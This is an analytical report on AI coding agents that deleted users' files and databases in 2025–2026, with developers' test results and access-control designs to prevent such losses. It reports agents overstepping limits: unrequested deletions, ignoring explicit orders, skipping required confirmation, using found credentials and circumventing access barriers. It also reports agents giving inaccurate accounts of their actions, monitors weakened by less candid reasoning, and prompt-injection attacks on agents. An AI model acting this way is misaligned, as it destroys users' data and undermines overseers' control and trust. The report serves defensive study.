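Security companies mostly treated the incident as a failure of access control. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called it a "predictable outcome" of how companies deploy agents, and Aaron Rose of Check Point recommended giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit from this explanation, but it fits the facts about the token. The technology critic David Gerard focused more on the model, telling Chandler that its errors cannot be fully eliminated and that vendors add guardrails afterwards.

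Cooper came close to the same view a few weeks later. Speaking generally on Latent Space's podcast *Railway*, he said that an agent let loose on production infrastructure without safe ways to copy and test things will destroy the database, and that this is "not a matter of if, but when". If such deletions are that predictable, calling this agent "rogue" explains little, and a platform that invites agents has to plan for the deletions.

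The table lists changes that each party could have made beforehand. The effects are judgements, since nobody can rerun the incident.

| Party | Possible change | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Apply the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API | An outage, but no lasting loss |
| Railway | Offer tokens that can manage only domains | Request refused, if Crane had chosen one |
| PocketOS | Keep a daily copy with another provider | An outage and up to a day's lost data |
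| PocketOS | Store no broad token where the agent could read it | No deletion, unless the agent found another token |
| Cursor | Require a person's approval for requests that delete resources | Depends on whether the person looked up the volume |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask before an unrequested deletion | Deletion less likely |

The missing delay at Railway was the most avoidable of these failures. Railway had already built the delay for its dashboard, and it did not depend on the customer, the harness or the model acting correctly. However, PocketOS also took a serious risk by having no recent copy of its data elsewhere.

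### Why written instructions failed

At both Replit and PocketOS, people had told the agents in writing not to take such actions. Lemkin had declared a freeze and required a preview of every change. Crane says that PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions both told the agent to avoid destructive actions. When the agent later replied to him, it quoted a rule against guessing and another that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Gizmodo described these as "apparently" instructions the agent had received, but Crane says they match Cursor's documented wording and his own rules.

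An instruction of this kind is text that the model receives along with the task, the files and any error messages. It makes some commands less likely, but no program checks the model's next command against it before running the command. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". By contrast, the platform applies a permission check to every request, whatever text the model has read.

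A list of forbidden actions, like Hardy's list of forbidden file names, can also leave gaps. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. A person would understand that someone who forbids erasing code history would also object to erasing the company's database, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply afterwards.

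A broader rule against damaging production would have helped only if the agent had recognised the volume as production. According to its reply, it assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Similarly, an order to leave production alone might not have stopped Grigorev's agent, which was carrying out a legitimate request to remove duplicates with a command that appeared to affect only those duplicates.

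Agents sometimes disobey instructions even when the wording is unambiguous. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the order and ran more commands. Prisma, which makes database tools, reports that agents often bypass written warnings, and that its own error messages made this easy because, when a warning stopped an automated run, they named the option that would override it. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the production database. AWS's error message for a protected server also names the option that would override the protection.

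These cases cannot show how often instructions fail, because deletions that instructions prevented go unreported. A clear rule may well prevent many mistakes, and it takes little effort to write. But Replit's agent had reportedly ignored earlier freezes, and Lemkin still relied on the next one while the agent had access to his live records. By then, only a technical restriction would have been a reasonable safeguard.

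### The agents' confessions as evidence

Lemkin and Crane asked their agents for an explanation, and much of the press coverage focused on the replies. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

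Such a reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model writes it afterwards from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the deletion and an angry question about it. That question is likely to draw an apologetic account of broken rules, whatever led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point, and Futurism warned that Crane's account was not wholly reliable because it relied on the agent's own diagnosis. A more concrete reason for doubt is that Replit's agent also said a rollback would fail, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

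Parts of the agent's confession can be checked. Crane knew whether he had asked for a deletion, and a log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent's claim that it "guessed" the volume belonged only to staging is harder to check, because it may have made that assumption before it sent the request, or it may never have considered which environment the volume was in and supplied the assumption later as a plausible excuse.

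The difference affects the remedy. Including the word "production" in the volume ID might correct a mistaken assumption, but it would help less if the agent was not considering the environment at all. Better evidence would come from records made before anyone asked for an explanation, such as which files the agent opened, the text the model generated just before the request, and Railway's log of what the token did.

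## Deletions by later models and how often they occur, July to November 2026

Newer models continued to delete data that their users wanted to keep. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within four days two people had reported serious losses caused by Sol, the most capable of them. Reports about Anthropic's Claude followed between August and November. Both companies test their models for destructive behaviour before release, and those tests give a rough estimate of how often it occurs, which is more reliable than one based on individual reports.

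### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

Matt Shumer, an AI investor, was using Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode called Ultra that gives the agent a lot of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of the task) ran this command during a clean-up on 10 July:

```
rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox
```

The command deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Here, the folder was Shumer's home directory, which on a Mac holds a user's documents, settings and most other files. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted most of the files.

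The mistake involved HOME, a variable that holds the location of the home directory. Programmers sometimes point HOME at a temporary folder so that a tool will write its files there. OpenAI's explanation, as The Decoder reports it, is that Sol tried to change HOME in this way and then deleted the real home directory by accident. This is an easy mistake to make. On a Mac, the following line prints the real home directory and not the temporary folder:

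```
HOME=/tmp/scratch echo "$HOME"
```

The shell, which interprets typed commands, fills in the old value of HOME before it applies the new one, so a deletion command written the same way would erase the real home directory. Sol may have made a different error with the same result.

On 13 July, Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, reported losing a production database after asking Sol for sample records for tests on his own computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* describes how the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that included `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The project's settings gave the live database's address for the test database, so the routine clean-up erased live records. A colleague who trusted the same setting could have done the same damage. Delete protection would not have helped, because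 the command went through the data plane.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in "a handful" of cases. It said the deletions occurred when users had turned on full access mode and were running the model without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files an agent can change. OpenAI called them an "honest mistake" but said they should not happen even in that mode. Its explanation fits Shumer's loss but not Lemos's, which did not involve HOME.

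OpenAI said it would add safeguards and revise its documentation to steer users towards safer permission modes. It noted in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document about its August update, that people using Sol in Codex still had the July version. Any protection they had gained by 6 August therefore probably came from the harness or the documentation, not from retraining the model.

### What OpenAI had disclosed at the release

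AI developers publish a "system card" with each major model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) the day before Shumer's loss. In it, the company warned that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. It attributed most such behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless clearly prohibited. It advised people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

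In one of OpenAI's examples, which came from its own staff, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In another example, when a job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine, much as the agent at PocketOS had used a token it found.

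The Decoder links the July deletions to these warnings, but the deletions resemble them only loosely. Sol ran its clean-up on the wrong virtual machines because it had substituted them for the ones the user named. In the July deletions, by OpenAI's account, it did not intend to delete anybody's home directory. A careful reader of the system card would have known to watch for overreach, but would have had less reason to expect that a clean-up of temporary files could erase a home directory.

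### Claude, August to November 2026

A developer on Reddit described a similar loss in August, involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the developer had asked the agent to back up a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes the Windows location `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. Seeing the second form, it apparently mistook the real user folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted it. The developer said the agent then replied, "Sorry, typo."

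In September, another Reddit user wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the story is hard to check. Directory links are one way a small clean-up on Windows can delete this many files. A link makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one, and a deletion tool that follows links erases the original folder's contents. A person or program that inspects only the link's location would see nothing wrong with the command.

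In the third case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. This case ended better because he recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*. Dropbox keeps deleted files on its own servers for a period, so an agent that can delete only the copies on a laptop cannot erase them. This is soft delete, provided by a different company from the one that supplied the agent. A backup folder on the same laptop would have been much less reliable, because the agent could have deleted that too.

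### Mistaken targets and unapproved deletions

Some of these agents deleted the wrong thing, while others deleted what they meant to delete but without permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a clear example of the second kind, from a test session. The model had received a reminder that it needed the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn of the conversation, before deleting any data. In its private reasoning, the model repeated the rule but then concluded that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough authorisation. It deleted all 120 jobs in the batch without asking the user, who may well have wanted them deleted.

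| Case | What went wrong | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer's home directory | Wrong value for a variable | A sandbox that excludes the home directory |
| Lemos's database | Live database listed as the test database | No production credentials in test settings |
| Backup on Windows | User folder taken for a stray backup | A sandbox that excludes the user folder |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | Substitutes chosen without asking | Permission to delete only the named machines |
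| Anthropic's 120 jobs | Required confirmation skipped | A harness that blocks deletion until the user confirms |

An instruction never to delete a user's files does little to prevent a deletion when the agent has misidentified those files as temporary. Putting valuable data out of the agent's reach helps more, as does looking up the target independently and showing what it contains. The command that erased Shumer's files included the full path, so the harness could have compared that path with the location of the home directory before running the command.

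Looking up the target does little to prevent an unapproved deletion, since the agent already has the right name. More information about the rules may not help either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the underlying model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. A check outside the model works regardless of how the model interprets the rule.

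Clear rules can still reduce overreach considerably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in simulated hacking exercises where the internet appeared to be available by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model went on to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. These figures concern attacks, not deletions, and the model often suspected that the exercise was simulated. But they compare the same model's behavior under different rules, and the Replit and PocketOS cases offer no such comparison.

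### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's main test of destructive behaviour gives a model a coding task in a folder where testers have planted changes that appear to come from the user. The model fails if it overwrites those changes. The first column of scores below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), and the second from the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026). Higher scores are better.

| Model | April 2026 | July 2026 |
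|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 |

Scores rose overall from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, with a small dip at GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell with the GPT-5.6 models. If the score is the share of tasks in which the planted changes survived, Sol destroyed them in 17 percent of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12 percent. Some of the decline may be because OpenAI had run earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, both in this test and in its products, but had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

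A model could get a perfect score on this test by doing nothing. OpenAI therefore also reports how often a model both completes the task correctly and preserves the planted changes. Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44, so more than half the time they failed the task or did not preserve the changes. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so failure is presumably much rarer in ordinary use.

The April card includes a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long session but keep the user's. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57 percent of cases. GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 8 percent, although it had scored 0.88 on the main test. A good score on one kind of deletion is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, and neither test resembles the mistake with HOME.

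In September, OpenAI reported results from simulated office work, including email, web browsing and project management. The testers wrote ambiguous instructions and included similar-looking resources to provoke mistakes, but every task could be completed safely. They ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user first. The table shows how often each model caused two kinds of harm.

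| Outcome | Luna | Terra | Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, no policy | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The policy eliminated the destructive actions that OpenAI counted, but it made little difference to service disruption, perhaps because a model is less likely to foresee that a command will interrupt a service. Users get the policy by default. It is hard to judge how reassuring the zeros are, because OpenAI gives percentages without the number of tasks. As a rule of thumb, if a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 tasks.

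Another OpenAI test starts just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and the model fails if it looks for a way around the barrier. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed 64 percent of the time and Astra 19 percent. Most of the situations had low stakes, but a company still should not assume that an agent will stop when the platform blocks it from deleting a protected database, particularly if the agent also has permission to turn the protection off.

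### A rate from simulated work

OpenAI's closest approximation to a rate for ordinary work comes from a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both Sol and Astra produce the next turn. Another model simulated the results of their commands, and a monitoring program rated each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

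Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135 percent of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063 percent). If each task is independent, the chance of at least one such flag in 1,000 tasks is about 74 percent for Sol and 47 percent for Astra (1 − (1 − 0.00063)¹⁰⁰⁰).

These figures are based on flags for eleven categories of misbehaviour, including disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data, so they are not deletion rates. Each measurement covers only one turn, and a long session contains many. OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from its customers'.

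The comparison also depends on the monitor, which bases its ratings on the model's written reasoning. Sol describes planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5, so a monitor could flag more of them even if their number had not changed. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, which could make it look safer than it is. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable from the commands alone, so these differences probably matter less for deletions than for subtler misconduct. Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned one.

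### Anthropic's audit and an outside benchmark

Anthropic does not publish a comparable percentage. Its audit of Opus 5 consisted of about 3,200 sessions in which one model invented situations to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the responses. Some sessions continued real ones in which a model had behaved destructively. One score was for "reckless tool-use", which Anthropic defines as consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have hard-to-reverse side effects.

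Later models have taken fewer reckless actions in Anthropic's tests. In its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than with Opus 4.7. In July it reported that reckless tool use was significantly lower in Opus 5, although that model ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on which situations the testers chose. Anthropic's own models also ran and scored the audit, and they may share blind spots with the model they were testing.

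The nearest thing to an independent benchmark comes from Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks. The benchmark measures whether instructions hidden in a file or web page can trick an agent into harmful actions, including destroying data. Anthropic reported that attackers given up to 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases and against Sol in 20.0 percent. OpenAI used a larger set of attacks and reported 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. Because the sets differ, the results can't be used to compare the resistance of Opus 5 and Astra. They also measure deception by an attacker, which played no part in the losses of Shumer, Lemos or Baude.

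### What incident collections can show

Collections of incidents are much more useful for learning how deletions happen than for estimating how often agents cause them. For example, they show that test settings sometimes point at live databases, which a company can check for in its own projects.

The AI Incident Database lists the losses of Shumer and Lemos as two incidents, both based on the same four articles. The OECD's incident monitor covers both in a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. The entry's AI-generated summary and classification list the coding agent's task as "content generation". The AI Incident Database also groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so its incident count might not change if a hundred more people lost their home directories to the same mistake.

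Striking stories are also more likely to reach these collections. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article reproduced in the database. People have little reason to report losing a folder that they restored in five minutes, and they cannot report a loss they have not yet noticed. Public stories may also be exaggerated. The developer in the Windows case wrote that the agent had deleted the "entire drive", but the command quoted by Tom's Hardware covered only the user's folder.

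Some collections of incidents come from companies that sell protection. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker, but Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian and benefits if the number seems alarming. Even if every case is genuine, the failure rate depends on the number of sessions. In a million sessions, 188 failures would be a rate of about 0.02 percent, and in a billion the rate would be a thousand times lower. A rising count could mean only that more people are using agents.

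Public reports also often lack the evidence needed to establish causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually exclude sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They recommend that companies keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give these to investigators. With such logs, an investigator could often tell whether an agent had mistaken the target or ignored a rule.

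### Data for a true rate

Calculating the rate of unwanted deletions requires the number of deletions and the number of sessions in which one could have occurred. OpenAI's "handful" is a vague count of the deletions and doesn't give the number of sessions. Sessions should be counted separately for each model and permission mode, since an agent that can only read files cannot delete any. A rate for full access mode would be more useful to someone deciding whether to turn it on than an average over all users.

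AI companies could estimate the first number by drawing a random sample of sessions, listing every deletion and asking users which ones they had wanted. This would pick up small losses that never become news. The sample would have to be large, because if one session in 10,000 ends in a serious unwanted deletion, 30,000 sessions would include only about three. The companies would also need to ask users again some weeks later, because some losses take time to notice.

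Aviation safety bodies collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, as Ezell and colleagues note. For agents, a near miss would be an attempted deletion that a sandbox, a permission check or delete protection blocked. These are probably far more common than completed deletions and are already in many companies' logs. They would also show which controls block the most deletions.

To judge whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace, a company would need the same figures for its staff, which are also scarce. Google assumed the 0.1 percent risk per person in its calculation. GitLab and Atlassian each described a single accident without reporting how many similar commands their engineers had run safely.

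## Giving agents less authority than the people they work for

Many agents have an administrator's permissions, so even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can do great damage. When a developer connects a coding agent to AWS, the agent normally uses credentials from the developer's computer. AWS warns that developers often give the agent their administrator login, a shared development role or even a production role. Companies made those roles broad because they expected a person to judge what to delete, but an agent can use them without that person's judgement.

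A rule that checks only the caller's role therefore cannot reserve an operation for humans. The policy on the orders database, for example, stops an agent running under the maintenance role. But if an engineer signs in as database-admin, which the policy exempts, and starts a coding agent in the same session, the agent's requests carry that role too, and AWS accepts them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, describes this as impersonation. Impersonation also makes the logs misleading, because they name the engineer for actions that the engineer may not have understood or wanted.

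Requiring proof that a person is present, such as a touch on a hardware key, can protect individual commands. But the agent keeps all its other permissions, so it makes sense to reduce those first.

### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent has its own identity, the platform can apply different rules to it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. Under delegation, the agent's token names both the person and the agent. In simplified form, it might contain:

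```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent" },
  "scope": "staging:read staging:restart"
}
```

The first line names the engineer who delegated the authority, and the second names the agent that is using it. The platform can then allow only what both may do. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds a third limit, the circumstances of the task, and calculates the agent's access as the overlap:

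*P*(effective) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(context)

Suppose the engineer may read, restart and delete databases, the agent's role lets it read, restart and create them, and the current task concerns only staging. The agent can read and restart databases in staging, but it cannot delete any, even though the engineer can.

Google Cloud gives each agent on its hosting platform an identity of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Agent identity*, the audit logs record both the agent and the person who delegated authority to it. Administrators can also write a policy that denies an action to every agent in the organisation, as Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* explains. Such a policy is close to a human-only rule, but it does not cover a coding agent on a laptop that uses an engineer's login.

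AWS marks the route that a request takes. It runs an MCP server through which agents can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. The server uses the caller's own credentials, so by default the agent can do whatever the caller can. However, AWS attaches a label to every request that passes through the server, and a policy can refer to that label:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
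  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

This policy stops an agent that goes through the MCP server from deleting a database, while still letting an engineer with the same role delete it from the console. AWS adds the label itself, so the agent cannot remove it. However, most coding agents can also run shell commands. If the agent uses AWS's ordinary command-line tool, the request has no label and the policy does not apply. AWS acknowledges this and tells customers to rely on narrow permissions in that case.

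### Short-lived tokens with few permissions

Giving an agent a separate identity achieves little if its permissions are as broad as the engineer's. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent will use every permission it has, and to ask how much damage it could do outside its intended task. For instance, an agent that analyses storage costs might wrongly conclude that production files are unused and delete them to save money. With read-only access, it could still reach the wrong conclusion but could not delete the files.

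Companies that write their own agents can narrow the permissions for each step. On AWS, the agent's software requests temporary credentials and attaches a session policy, which sets limits that last as long as the credentials. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its role and the session policy. If the role allows reading and deletion but the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. Companies that use ready-made coding agents cannot change the software to do this, so they need to create a narrow role in advance. They can also set a permission boundary, which caps the permissions that role can ever have.

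The difficulty is knowing which permissions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent chooses its steps as it works, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry to help answer this question, among others, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST. Deletion may be an easier case than most, because an agent that investigates a fault or writes code seldom needs to delete production data. A company can withhold that permission without predicting the agent's other steps.

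An expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token more than the damage from an agent's mistakes, because an agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000 before a one-hour token expires. South suggests also limiting how many operations a token allows. A limit of five deletions would have stopped Atlassian's script early, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database.

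### Credentials out of reach, and a sandbox

Giving an agent a narrow token does not help if it finds a broader one, as the agent at PocketOS did. OpenAI's Sol searched for stored credentials when it could not read some files. According to NIST, people often leave such credentials unprotected in settings files, notes and logs.

A safer arrangement keeps the credentials in a separate program, sometimes called a broker or gateway. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent never sees the credential, so it cannot copy it to another machine or use it for something else. But the broker will still forward a harmful request if its rules allow it, so, like Google's intermediary program for production, it could become a confused deputy.

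Google Cloud ties each agent's token to a certificate, so a stolen token does not work without the matching key. This protects against a thief on another computer, but not when the agent that legitimately holds the token and key picks the wrong target.

If a sandbox contains only a copy of one project, a command like the one that erased Shumer's home directory would destroy only that copy. Zhou and Zhang note that such limits also cover actions that a check on the agent's tool calls may miss. But a sandbox alone does not protect remote systems. If it contains a production token and allows internet connections, the agent can delete a database with one web request. The sandbox therefore also needs to exclude production credentials and restrict connections to a list of permitted network addresses.

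### Separating the proposal from the change

These measures work well for agents that read and test things. Some agents also need to change production, and a company can allow this without letting them make the change directly. The agent writes a proposal, such as an edit to a Terraform file, and a separate service with its own credentials applies it after the required checks. Grigorev adopted a manual version of this after his loss.

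*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines each level of agent autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. An agent at a middle level can draft a change but cannot apply it. The paper also reviews agents for running networks and computer systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that make changes. That is a good reason to keep permission to read separate from permission to make changes, even for an agent with an excellent record at diagnosis.

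The split also means that something can go wrong between the approval and the change. The service needs a way to check that the operation it is about to perform is the one somebody approved.

### KedgeFlow

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system built around this problem. The paper considers three cases: an agent gets approval for one target and then sends the request with another, two tasks use the same approval at the same moment, and a lost response leads the agent to repeat an operation that had already worked.

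In KedgeFlow, a controller checks the agent's proposal against policy and evidence. If the proposal passes, the controller signs a grant that permits one exact operation on one exact target. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which holds the credentials for the target. Each grant draws on a single-use allowance, and a shared store records when the gateway has used it.

Suppose an agent proposes to drain test-4, a test machine, which would take it out of service for maintenance. The proposal names the machine and gives the current version number of its record, 17. The controller approves the proposal and signs a grant that also identifies the agent, the user it works for and the grant's expiry time. The agent then reads a maintenance guide containing an attacker's hidden instructions and sends the grant with a request to drain prod-db-1, a production database server.

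The gateway first checks who is calling and whether the signature on the grant is genuine. Both checks succeed, since this is the right agent with a real grant. It then compares the request with the grant:

| | Grant | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Drain | Drain |
| Target | test-4 | prod-db-1 |
| Expected version | 17 | 17 |

The targets differ, so the gateway refuses the request before using the allowance or obtaining a credential. Nothing reaches prod-db-1, and the agent can still use the grant on test-4 until it expires. An ordinary token that covered draining on both machines would have let the request through.

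If the agent had asked for test-4, the gateway would have marked the allowance as used, obtained a temporary credential, checked that the policy was still current and sent the request. The target would then drain the machine only if its record was still at version 17, so the request would fail if staff had changed the machine after the approval. The target has to compare the version and make the change in a single step, because if the gateway compared the version beforehand, somebody could change the machine before the request arrived.

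He and Yu tested these protections with a script that played the part of a compromised agent:

| What the script tried | Result |
|---|---|
| A different target from the one in the grant | Refused |
| An altered grant | Refused, because the signature no longer matched |
| 32 requests at once with one grant | One succeeded and 31 failed |
| The same request again after a lost response | Refused, because the allowance was used |
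| Direct requests to the target, without the gateway | Refused, for lack of a valid credential |
| A harmful request under a deliberately lax policy | Carried out |

In a separate test, either 32 or 128 programs competed for each of 82 allowances. They made 6,560 attempts, and exactly one succeeded for each allowance. An attempt succeeds only if the store lists the allowance as unused, and the store marks it as used in the same step, so every later attempt fails. The software passed all 58 of its tests, including one that contained 12 attack scenarios, among them those in the table.

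The tests ran on one computer with a simulated target and did not use a language model. They show that the software follows its rules, but not how often a real agent would run into problems. He and Yu did not measure delay or throughput, so the software's effect on speed is unknown.

The guarantees also rest on several assumptions. Attackers must not control the controller or its signing keys. Every route to the target must pass through the gateway, including shells, administrators' tools and old tokens, and a company has to find and close any routes that bypass it itself. Nobody may restore the shared store to an earlier state, because used allowances would become valid again. This last assumption is awkward because staff restore earlier copies after a data loss.

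KedgeFlow also handles each target separately. In an example from He and Yu, a service has three machines and needs two to keep running. Two agents could each hold a valid grant to drain a different machine, and together they would take the service down. Google's safety service for production, described earlier, coordinates such requests, but KedgeFlow does not yet. If the gateway crashes after using an allowance, the record may not show whether the change happened. KedgeFlow deliberately does not retry, so somebody has to check the target.

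The lax-policy test is the most relevant to accidental deletions. A grant prevents the agent from switching targets after approval, but an agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one will name the wrong volume in its proposal. If the controller approves that proposal, the gateway will delete the production volume.

### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, deals mainly with the decision to approve. In the proposed system, software turns the agent's request into a "contract", a structured description of the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and the way to undo it. Another component collects evidence, such as error rates, current settings and the incident ticket, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of the evidence changes.

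The system then scores how serious the change could be:

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*

*B* stands for blast radius, *P* for any extra privileges the change requires, *D* for the sensitivity of the data, *I* for how hard the change is to reverse, and *U* for uncertainty about the evidence. Security engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with experts' judgements. The score, together with the company's policies, places each change at one of six levels:

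| Level | Example | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of services | The agent drafts and a person submits |
| 2 | Restarting a service that stores no data | An automatic policy check |
| 3 | Undoing a software release | Evidence and a vote by automated reviewers |
| 4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | The same, plus signatures from several people |
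| 5 | Deleting audit logs | Agents may not do it |

At level 4, each person signs the contract and the evidence digest together. If an operator approves opening port 443 on one firewall during an outage, the signature will not work for port 22, another firewall or different evidence. The system combines the signatures, the contract and the digest in a certificate, which a broker that holds the credentials checks just before the change. The broker also checks that the certificate has not expired or been revoked, and that the target has not changed too much since the approval. If it cannot get current revocation information, it refuses changes at levels 3 and 4.

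This could help with mistaken targets, depending on the evidence. If the evidence for the PocketOS request had included the volume's environment and recent activity, an approver would have seen that the volume was in production. But somebody has to program the collector to look these things up, and He and Yu concede that a trusted source can supply false or outdated information. A signature proves which evidence the system presented, but it doesn't prove that the evidence was right or that the person read it.

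The certificate may also protect less well than a KedgeFlow grant against repeated requests. The broker's listed checks do not include one for prior use, so a repeated request might succeed until the certificate expires. KedgeFlow's single-use allowance would prevent this, and the two designs could work together.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 sample changes, including firewall edits, software releases and deletions. Three engineers first labelled the correct decision for each change. The prototype then processed the set five times, for a total of 2,500 attempts.

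| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval by policy check alone, median | 1.84 ms |
| Approval by automated reviewers, median | 185 ms |
| Approval by automated reviewers, 95th percentile | 380 ms |
| Broker's check before the change, median | 0.15 ms |
| Time for a revocation to reach the brokers, 95th percentile | 12.4 ms |
| Agreement with the engineers on the type of approval | 96.8% |
| Unsafe changes approved | 0.4% |
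| Reduction in human approvals | 68.2% |
| Storage for each certificate | 3.4 KB |

The delays are negligible compared with the time a person takes to respond. The system also needs little storage, about 3.4 gigabytes for a million changes. The error rates matter more. If the 0.4 percent is a share of all attempts, the prototype approved 10 unsafe changes out of 2,500, and a company whose agents proposed 1,000 similar changes a day could expect about four unsafe approvals a day. A company using such a system would still need soft delete and immutable copies.

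Even with fewer approvals, people would still review roughly 320 of every 1,000 changes, enough to make careless approval a concern. All these figures come from a single workstation with simulated targets, and the sample probably contains more dangerous changes than an ordinary day's work. He and Yu also designed the system they tested, and nobody has yet reported results from using it in a real company.

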